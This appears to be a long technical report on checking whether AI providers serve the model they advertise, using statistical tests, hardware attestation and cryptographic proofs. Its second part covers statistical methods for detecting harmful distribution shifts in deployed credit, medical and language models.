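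Providers may have reasons to hide a substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised copy under the same name. A provider may also redirect requests to another model when its servers are busy, without meaning to deceive anyone. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version on a rough measure of how the model used tools. The gap could be due to substitution or faulty software, but in either case an assessment of the original would not describe what customers were using.

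### Model substitution and the weakness of software tests

Cai and colleagues call a provider honest if its endpoint gives each possible reply the same probability as the advertised model does, for every prompt that users might send. Formally, the endpoint's *P*_actual(*y*|*x*) must equal the advertised model's *P*_spec(*y*|*x*) for every such prompt *x* and reply *y*. If they differ for some prompt, the provider has substituted the model. The definition covers smaller models, quantised copies, fine-tuned versions and models from other companies. It concerns only behaviour, so different weights that produced the same probabilities would not count as a substitution.

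Most of the experiments concerned quantisation, which changes behaviour very little. Classifiers trained on 10,000 replies from each version of four models distinguished quantised copies from originals with only about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When asked to identify themselves, models usually named their family and developer, but gave their size or level of quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time. Benchmarks did not help much either, since Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its quantised copy scored 77.8%.

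The model equality test of Gao and colleagues had a power below 20% for smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantised copy, its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. A company could produce such a mixture by redirecting some of its traffic to a quantised copy at busy times. Exact comparison instead raised too many alarms. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to commercial services hosting two open models, with each model set to choose its most likely token at every step. The replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, so this test would have flagged every provider.

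Log probabilities gave the strongest signal, but they varied between serving programs and between types of GPU (the graphics processors that run most AI models), even in controlled conditions. Many providers also return few or none. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method is reliable against a determined provider, which may treat test queries differently from ordinary ones. They see secure hardware as the strongest alternative.

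This verdict sets a high standard. Ruling out a lightly quantised copy is much harder than checking whether a different model has replaced the expected one, and later tests have done well at the easier task.

### Ranking replies against a trusted copy

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a test for open-weight models, which an assessor can run locally. The assessor takes 100 prompts from real conversations and, for each one, collects one reply from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. The assessor then scores every reply and notes where the endpoint's score ranks among the local ones.

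If the two models match, the endpoint's reply is simply one more draw from the same source. Nothing sets it apart from the other 100, so its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions, from below all the local scores to above them all. This is true for every prompt, whatever scores that prompt tends to produce, so the assessor can pool results from very different prompts. The position becomes a number between 0 and 1:

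*r* = (number of lower local scores + *U* × number of equal local scores) / 100

Here *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Over many prompts, matching models give values of *r* spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the endpoint's replies are less typical than the copy's, high values become too common.

The score is the average log-rank. At each step the local model ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely, and the average is taken over the logarithms of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A three-token reply whose tokens ranked first, first and third would score (0 + 0 + 1.10)/3, or about 0.37. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and found that this one separated models best.

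The Cramér–von Mises test then measures how far the values are from even spacing:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give an *ω*² of about 0.02, which would not be unusual if the models matched. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61, which would occur less than 5% of the time if they did. An even spread does not prove that the models are identical, because different replies can have the same log-rank.

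Zhu and colleagues replaced a share of the endpoint's replies with a variant's, varied that share from none to all, and averaged the test's statistical power over that range. A test that could not detect the substitution would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

| Variant and test | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy, rank test | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 4-bit copy, model equality test | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
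| 8-bit copy, rank test | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 8-bit copy, model equality test | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The rank test was better at detecting the 4-bit copies, which store weights very coarsely, but neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit ones. This supports Cai and colleagues' findings on mild quantisation. The rank test did well on fine-tuned variants. When Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama and Mistral on 500 examples of either harmless or harmful instructions, the test detected a difference within the first pass through the examples. Log probability tracking had struggled with LoRA, although the training settings were different.

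On commercial endpoints, the rank test reported a difference in 96% of trials for Llama at the provider Nebius and 99% at Novita. For Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the model equality test reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test did so in only 19%. The service had left out a space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers restored it, the equality test reported a difference in 21% of trials.

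### Comparing simple choices

An assessor has no local copy of a closed model, so *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's own endpoint as the reference when checking a reseller. Its method, distributional fingerprint auditing, uses five questions that require a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Even when told to choose at random, language models pick some answers more often than others, and these answers vary from model to model. The auditor puts each question to the developer's endpoint 1,000 times and stores the counts, then puts it to the reseller 50 times.

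A chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts for each question and gives a p-value, *p*ⱼ. The auditor combines the five p-values with the Cauchy combination test:

*T* = (1/5) × Σ tan(π(½ − *p*ⱼ))

combined *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π

The tangent turns a very small p-value into a very large number and a p-value near 0.5 into a number near zero, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the first contributes about 318 to the sum and the others contribute almost nothing. *T* is then about 64, and the combined p-value is about 0.005.

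Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from ten families, including recent GPT and Claude models. They treated each model in turn as the advertised one and replaced it with each of the other 15, running 1,000 audits on each of the 240 pairs. The audits clearly distinguished replacements from honest service, even when both models came from the same family. In the weakest case, where Tencent's Hy3 replaced GLM-5.3, the average p-value was only about 0.005. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored reference cost at most $0.96.

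For the same four models, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. However, only one in 16 of the decisions behind each figure concerned an honest endpoint, so the false alarm rate could have been as high as 8%. The 16 models were also distinct products, so the results do not show whether the method can detect a quantised copy.

The method can also raise an alarm when the reseller is running the advertised model. Miao and colleagues changed the advertised model's settings in 26 ways without replacing the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under each minor change, such as a neutral standing instruction. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% under moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the large changes, such as being given a persona. A hidden instruction may well matter to an assessor, but an alarm alone is not evidence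 that the reseller has swapped the model.

After an alarm, the auditor can look for the stored reference that best fits the replies. In simulations with 15 candidates, this method identified the replacement 98% of the time with five replies per question. It can only identify models on the auditor's list. If the reseller replaces only some of the replies, the same calculation estimates the share replaced. The typical error is about six percentage points when the true share is half and the auditor has 250 replies.

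Both tests depend on a reference the assessor trusts. The rank test needs published weights, and distributional fingerprint auditing relies on the official endpoint. If the developer of a closed model changes the official endpoint, the assessor can only compare its replies with ones stored earlier, unless the developer supplies some kind of proof of which model is running.

### Weight hashes and hardware attestation

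The simplest proof of identity is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. An assessor can record the hash of the certified weights and later compare it with the hash of the provider's current file. This takes very little effort, but the provider must let the assessor, or someone the assessor trusts, read the file. A matching hash proves that the file is unchanged, but not that the server used it to answer a particular customer.

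Hardware attestation links a model file to the machine that loaded it. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what happens inside. The processor hashes the software and model it has loaded and signs a report of the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published values. A hash does not reveal what a program does, so someone must also have inspected the serving software to confirm that it uses the model.

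Cai and colleagues measured how much the secure mode slowed one Nvidia H100 GPU running a model with 8 billion weights. It reduced the number of tokens produced per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. The wait for the first token rose by 9–16%. These slowdowns are small, but the experiment did not cover many GPUs working together, which the largest models need.

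The provider has to buy suitable hardware, run its service in the secure mode and publish the reports. The customer has to trust the manufacturer. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee. This matters because the provider being checked often has the machine in its own building.

### Cryptographic proofs

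A provider can prove cryptographically which model produced a reply, without relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that binds it to one set of weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that reply. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights.

Checking a computation can take much less computation than repeating it. Suppose a server returns a matrix *C* as the product of *A* and *B*. The checker picks a random list of numbers, *v*, and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying *A* by *B* in the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. A wrong *C* will almost certainly fail, provided the server could not predict *v*. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of this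 random check to cover every step from prompt to reply.

Until recently this was hopelessly slow. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model made by Meta. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, handles about 110 tokens per second on the same model with one GPU when it proves requests in batches. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a rival system with a different balance of strengths:

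| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | about 32 billion weights |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Covers random choice of tokens | No | Yes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB (1,024 tokens) | 141 MB (4,096 tokens) |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Computing time compared with an ordinary reply | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |

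The figures in the last row have different baselines. FlashProve's developers compared it with vLLM, a fast and widely used serving program, while Solberg used an engine built for Sable. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is too much to pay for every message in a busy service but affordable for spot checks. Sable is suitable only for open models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

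Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that the provider may not normally serve. The developers converted the models to whole-number arithmetic to avoid the rounding differences that affect ordinary serving. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86% of positions in a standard set of texts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary serving matched the top choice of FlashProve's converted model at every token. FlashProve has a looser setting that tolerates such differences but gives less assurance. An exact proof requires the provider to serve the converted model, so the assessor should examine that version.

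In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to remove this obstacle by proving replies from ordinary serving, including the random choice of tokens. Producing a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not yet completed the argument that this version hides the weights.

Designs that require less computation from the provider give up part of the guarantee or shift work to the customer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only the neurons along a path through the network. The provider needs milliseconds to prepare the evidence, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier full proof of a 7-billion-weight model. *Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with Meta's model by coincidence, describes a method in which the customer's computer checks the server's work as the reply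 arrives. This method needs 3.3 GB of stored data for Llama 4, and the server only has to produce the reply.

Even a valid proof requires some trust in people and software. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove its protocol sound, but do not promise that their paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match.

### Repeating the computation

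Someone who holds the weights can check a reply by running the model again. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens, compresses each set into 258 bytes, and sends them with the reply. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the values.

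Rounding affects large values less than small ones, but some differences remain. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its size, and a string of digits. TOPLOC raises an alarm if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much. Across honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the prompt, and nearly all differed when they used a different model. They report no false alarms and no missed changes. They chose the thresholds after seeing results from the same experiments, which makes the error rates look better, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

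Recording the values takes the provider about a quarter of a millisecond per token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in a project that trained a model partly on computers its organisers did not control. Checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation, and random spot checks gave contributors a reason to be honest throughout. TOPLOC has trouble detecting slight fine-tuning and some reductions in precision. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it also proves only that the named model processed the text, not that the model generated it.

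Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words. Many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

total for token *i* = logit *i* + *T* × noise *i*

Here *T* is the temperature. The noise comes from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. A checker who knows the seed can therefore reproduce the noise and predict the token. Suppose tokens A and B have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, noise of 0.3 and 1.1, and a temperature of 1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the model should return B. The checker records a gap of zero if the provider returned B and 0.3 if it returned A.

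Checkers agree with honest providers on more than 98% of tokens. Averaging the gaps between provider and checker over many tokens reveals systematic differences. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing intermediate results at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does, and needed two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation.

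These results answer part of Cai and colleagues' objection to log probabilities. Noise prevents an exact match, but a checker can measure its distribution. Karvonen and colleagues ran the genuine model on several types of GPU and recorded the size of the gaps. An endpoint is suspect only if its average gap lies outside that range. Log probability tracking handles noise similarly.

The more set-ups the checker accepts as honest, the wider the accepted range becomes and the more changes it can hide. For one model, accepting two types of GPU made a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 hard to detect with the standard score. Running the same model on another serving program produced gaps about as large as those from reduced precision. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of the accepted range and acknowledge that users must decide which differences to tolerate.

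### When a provider will not cooperate

The access problem that Cai and colleagues raised remains. TOPLOC needs the provider to record internal values, and Token-DiFR normally needs the provider to share its seeds and its method for choosing tokens. Both also require a copy of the weights, so an outside assessor of a closed model would need white-box access or have to rely on someone who has it. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs can keep the weights secret, but only the provider can produce this evidence.

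Without cooperation, an assessor can still run the rank test on an open model, or use Token-DiFR at temperature zero, which requires no seed. For a closed model sold through a reseller, the developer's endpoint can serve as the reference. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the assessor has only the endpoint's past replies as a reference. An assessor could make attestation or proof a condition of certification, but Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

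Even a perfect proof of which model is running would not show that the model is still fit for use, since a recession could make the bank's predictions worse without any change to its certified model.

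## Monitoring for changes that do harm

A model can get worse without changing, and some changes do no harm, so some researchers want tools to measure the harm itself. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that a tool should raise an alarm only when performance has clearly fallen by more than an agreed amount, since needless alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the data gave a highly significant result, although none of the changes mattered in practice.

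The assessor first has to choose a loss function, which scores the harm from each decision. The model's risk is its expected loss, which equals its error rate if wrong decisions score 1 and right ones score 0. The bank could also give a higher loss to approving someone who defaults than to refusing someone who would have repaid. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk above an agreed limit, such as five percentage points above its level at certification. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs losses with a known maximum, so it suits counts of errors better than sums of money.

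### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers write *X* for a model's inputs and *Y* for the correct answers, or labels. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, *P*(*X*), changes, but the relation between inputs and correct answers, *P*(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. This would happen if the bank began to attract younger applicants who repaid as reliably as similar applicants always had. In a concept shift, *P*(*Y*|*X*) changes. A recession may cause one by making people with the same income and debts as before more likely to default.

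In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the covariate shift is probably harmless, because the training data include many young adults and their risk is easy to predict. A shift to patients much older than those in the training data could do harm. So could a new microbe especially dangerous to children, which would cause a concept shift even if the mix of patients stayed the same.

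Data can also undergo label shift, in which some correct answers become more or less common but the cases with each answer look the same as before. Suppose the bank's model misjudges 40% of the applicants who would default and 5% of those who would repay. If 10% of applicants would default, its error rate is 8.5%. The error rate rises to 12% if the share of defaulters rises to 20%, and falls to about 6.8% if the share falls to 5%. A test for any change in the data could flag both shifts, although only the rise in defaulters makes the model less accurate.

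Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that a disease can become more common during an epidemic while mutations alter its symptoms. They therefore base the alarm on how much harm a shift does, whatever its kind. The kind of shift still matters to an assessor without labels, who can see a change in the inputs but not a change in the correct answers.

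### Tracking the error rate

When the correct answers become known, the assessor can track the running risk, which is the average risk over all decisions since monitoring began. The true value is unknown, so Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate a lower confidence bound for it, *L*ₜ, after each decision *t*. They also calculate an upper bound, *U*, for the risk at certification, using a labelled sample from that time. The alarm rule is:

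raise an alarm when *L*ₜ > *U* + tolerance

If the model erred on 10% of the 1,000 cases in a certification sample, *U* might be about 12.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm would sound once the assessor could be confident that the running risk was above 17.5%.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a single check at a date fixed in advance, because false alarms build up when a test is repeated. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of data with a constant average and used a bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met this target when checked once, but when it was checked continually, it had soon been wrong at least once in well over 10% of the sequences. Dividing the 10% among all the checks brought the error rate back within the limit, but made the bound so cautious that it would take longer to detect real problems.

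Their solution is a bound that is valid at all times at once. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is above the limit. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each decision changes the amount as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ* × (*Z* − *m*))

Here *m* is the limit, *Z* is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the result. Suppose the bank's certificate sets a fixed limit of 15% and the gambler always uses a *λ* of 2. Each wrong decision then multiplies the wealth by 2.7, and each right one by 0.7:

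| Decision | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.70 |
| 2 | Wrong | 1.89 |
| 3 | Wrong | 5.10 |
| 4 | Right | 3.57 |
| 5 | Wrong | 9.64 |
| 6 | Wrong | 26.04 |

If the true error rate is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.7 + 0.85 × 0.7 = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, a result known as Ville's inequality. An assessor who raises an alarm at 20 units can therefore check after every decision, for as long as the model runs, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In this example, the assessor raises the alarm at the sixth decision. Four errors in six decisions is an extreme case. With a true error rate of 30%, these bets would take roughly 60 decisions to reach 20 units.

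A computer finds the lower bound by playing the same game against every possible limit. The bound is the lowest limit at which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. This bound assumes a constant error rate. When the rate may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound that holds for the running average of the error rate.

The first experiment used a network trained to recognise clean images of handwritten digits. The network received distorted images in batches of 50, and the method tested for a ten-point rise in its error rate. The procedure was repeated 50 times for each distortion. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise an alarm, but moving the digits within the image did. Moving a digit is arguably the least disruptive of the three to a person, so an assessor judging by eye might have worried about the wrong distortion. In a second experiment,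 which added three levels of fog to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm.

The running average can react slowly after a long period of good performance. If the bank's model has a 10% error rate for 1,000 decisions and then a 20% error rate, the average will take another 1,000 decisions to reach 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every decision and raise an alarm when any test does. With so many tests, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee concerns the average time until one does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is shorter when the model's average loss rises more.

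### Adjusting for harmless changes in the inputs

WATCH, a system by Prinster and colleagues, also uses bets, but the bets are on how each new prediction error ranks among the errors in a set of earlier cases. WATCH turns each rank into a p-value. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run of small p-values means that errors have become unusually large. A gambler who bets on small p-values multiplies their wealth by 1.5 − *p* each time, so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48.

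To avoid alarms about harmless covariate shifts, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current ones. Suppose a model predicts patients' medical costs. In four earlier cases, it was wrong by $1,000 and $2,000 for young patients and by $6,000 and $8,000 for old ones. It is now wrong by $7,000 for another old patient. One of the five errors is larger than this new one, so the p-value is between 1/5 and 2/5, and a random number determines where in that range it falls. If old patients have become three times as common relative to young ones, each old patient's error counts three times. The p-value then lies between 3/11 and 6/11, so the new error looks less surprising.

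A second monitor, which looks only at inputs, tells WATCH when to start this reweighting and helps to diagnose the shift:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Covariate shift mild enough to adjust for |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too large to adjust for |
| Detects no change | Alarm | Concept shift |

WATCH cannot detect harm without labels, because its main monitor needs the correct answer to every case. Only the input monitor works without them. The reweighting also depends on an accurate estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed, so an alarm may mean that this estimate is wrong.

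In an experiment on medical costs, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's predicted cost ranges still contained the true cost at least 90% of the time, as intended. The unweighted version of the method raised an alarm anyway, and WATCH did not. They then introduced concept shifts and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, counting how many cases each needed to detect the shift, on average over 200 runs. They ran each method in a version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm and in a change-detection version that limits how often false alarms occur:

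| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, change detection | Podkopaev and Ramdas, change detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast in the first version, but most of that advantage disappears in the second. However, computing time grows much faster for Podkopaev and Ramdas's change-detection version as cases accumulate, because it keeps starting new tests.

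The two methods also test for different things. Podkopaev and Ramdas had already criticised the unweighted version of this kind of bet because its wealth followed similar paths under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. Reweighting accounts for some harmless changes, but a WATCH alarm still does not mean that errors have passed an agreed limit. WATCH can also bet on errors being unusually small, so it may raise an alarm because the model has improved. If the requirement is a maximum error rate, an assessor would do better to track that rate directly.

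Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theorem behind WATCH's false alarm guarantee. The original left out the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. The setting in their experiments meets this condition.

### Monitoring with few labels

Both methods assume that correct answers arrive reasonably soon. Solozobov puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. For other systems, such as a language model that answers customers' questions, staff could label an answer on the same day, but labelling every answer would cost too much.

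Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guesses. A second model guesses the correct answers to the unlabelled cases, and the true labels show how far its guesses distort the result:

estimated risk = average guessed loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − guessed loss) on labelled cases

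Suppose the second model's guesses imply an error rate of 8% on 1,000 unlabelled cases. On 50 labelled cases, its guesses imply 10%, but the true rate is 14%. The guesses were four points too low on the cases the assessor could check, so the assessor adds four points to the 8% and estimates an error rate of 12%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because the second term corrects for that model's mistakes. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, which tightens the confidence bound and triggers the alarm sooner. The method can also learn from past data how much weight to give the second model's guesses. It then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, with the same kind of guarantee against false alarms.

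In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In the first experiment, they added more and more noise to photographs that a network had to classify. The true running risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm.

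The next experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. The questions got harder from step 200, and the risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using labels alone. The quality of the second model made a bigger difference. With the method's adaptive weighting, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

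The gain from guessed labels was therefore modest, and the delays were still long. The experiments generally allowed a total false alarm rate of up to 25%. An assessor who wanted a 5% limit would have to wait longer.

Zhang and colleagues call their guarantee assumption-free because it does not depend on the type of shift or the quality of the second model, but it does require the labelled cases to be a random sample of the current ones. Staff can meet this condition for a language model by grading randomly chosen answers. The bank would find it harder because it first learns the outcomes of borrowers who default early, and a sample of these would make its model look worse than it is.

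### The limit on detection without labels

With no labels at all, some harm is impossible to detect. Suppose the bank's records contain these two cases:

| Year | Income | Debt | Model's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40,000 | $10,000 | Will repay | Repaid |
| 2026 | $40,000 | $10,000 | Will repay | Defaulted |

Without the last column, the two cases are the same apart from the date. A monitor that uses only inputs and predictions would calculate the same result for both, and more such cases or a better calculation would not help. A label-free monitor therefore cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs and the model's outputs looking the same.

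Developers of label-free monitors therefore have to assume that harm will leave some trace in the inputs or outputs. They often assume that the model will keep making mistakes on the same kinds of case, so that harm appears as a rise in the number of those cases.

### Learning where the model makes mistakes

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, called an error estimator, on labelled data from before deployment. It predicts how large the deployed model's error will be on a given input. This can be easier than predicting the right answer. For example, a bank might know that its model does badly on self-employed applicants without knowing which of them will default.

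The estimator only has to rank cases roughly from low to high error. Amoukou and colleagues use more labelled data to choose two thresholds, one for what counts as a high error and one for when to flag a case. They pick the pair that catches the most high-error cases while keeping the share of flags that are wrong below a maximum, such as 20%. After deployment, they count the flagged cases and rely on this inequality:

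share of high-error cases ≥ share flagged now − share wrongly flagged before deployment

Suppose the estimator flagged 12% of all cases as having high errors before deployment, with 10% of all cases flagged correctly and 2% wrongly. If it now flags 20%, at least 18% of cases should have high errors. The method raises an alarm if the increase from 10% is larger than it allows for chance and any agreed tolerance.

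The inequality holds if wrong flags are no more common than before. In the experiments, this assumption was true only about half the time, but when it was false, the excess was often below one percentage point. The assumption protects only against false alarms. In a recession, the bank's model might start to make errors on salaried applicants whom the estimator had always rated as easy. The number of flags would not change, so the monitor would miss the harm even though its assumption held.

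Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets by leaving some kinds of case out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. Their method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have flagged if it had been given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. These shifts suited the method because the harm came from recognisable groups that were missing from the model's training data.

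Amoukou and colleagues also tested their method on natural shifts in US census data. They trained a separate model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then tested each model on data from other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, although they counted any rise in error as harmful, however small. Only about 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from this monitor would therefore be good evidence of a problem, but the lack of one would give an assessor little assurance that the model was still working well.

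### Forcing a model to contradict itself

Other label-free monitors miss fewer harmful shifts but raise more false alarms. Detectron, an earlier method, trains new models to disagree with the original model's predictions on new data while still doing well on familiar data. If this is easy, the new data are probably unlike the old. On a health dataset, Amoukou and colleagues found that Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, compared with 74% for their own method, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of theirs.

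*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A user supplies a table of labelled examples and some new rows, and the model predicts the labels for the new rows without further training. Methods such as Detectron are hard to apply here because users don't train a model of their own.

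The CALD method briefly fine-tunes the last part of the model to contradict its own earlier predictions for a batch of new rows while still giving the right answers for a small labelled set from before deployment, called the anchor. If the new rows resemble the anchor, learning to contradict those predictions interferes with the right answers, and the loss on the anchor stays high. Unfamiliar rows interfere less, so the loss falls further. CALD raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low compared with earlier runs on familiar data.

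Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets. They called a shift harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. They also tested 15 simpler methods. Averaging the rates in their main results over each group of seven datasets gives:

| Method | Harmful batches detected | Silence on benign batches |
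|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model's confidence in its top answer | 95% | 45% |
| Distance from familiar data (relative Mahalanobis) | 65% | 61% |

CALD with TabICL has the best balance of these four, but monitoring the model's confidence does almost as well. Results also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On a set of census records, the shift made the model 9.4 points more accurate. CALD correctly raised no alarms, while 12 of the 15 simpler methods raised an alarm on every batch. On bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, CALD raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches.

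Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. The anchor loss responds to changes anywhere in the inputs, but accuracy depends only on how many cases fall where the model makes mistakes. The researchers think a better monitor would probably need a second signal tied to those cases. CALD's false alarm guarantee covers only batches that have not shifted, so it does not limit alarms about benign shifts. The method does not cover concept shift.

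### Alerts for credit and fraud models

Solozobov's proposal, published in April 2026, covers what an organisation should do with such signals. It treats records showing that a model works as intended as "governance evidence", which loses value as conditions change. The organisation runs several label-free monitors side by side, and the number that cross their thresholds sets the severity of an alert. A severe alert might lead the organisation to check more decisions by hand or return to an older model.

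Two of the four monitors in the test used the population stability index, a common measure in banking. The index is calculated by dividing cases into groups and adding up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) for each group. If the share of low-income applicants rises from 20% to 40% and the share of all other applicants falls from 80% to 60%, the index is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20. Lenders often treat a value above 0.2 as a warning, and Solozobov used a threshold of 0.25.

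Solozobov tested the proposal on past loans rather than live decisions, using 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018 by Lending Club, an American lender. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans scored the later ones, and Solozobov added artificial shifts to some versions of the data. The data covered only accepted applicants, so they could not show how the model would have scored those the lender refused.

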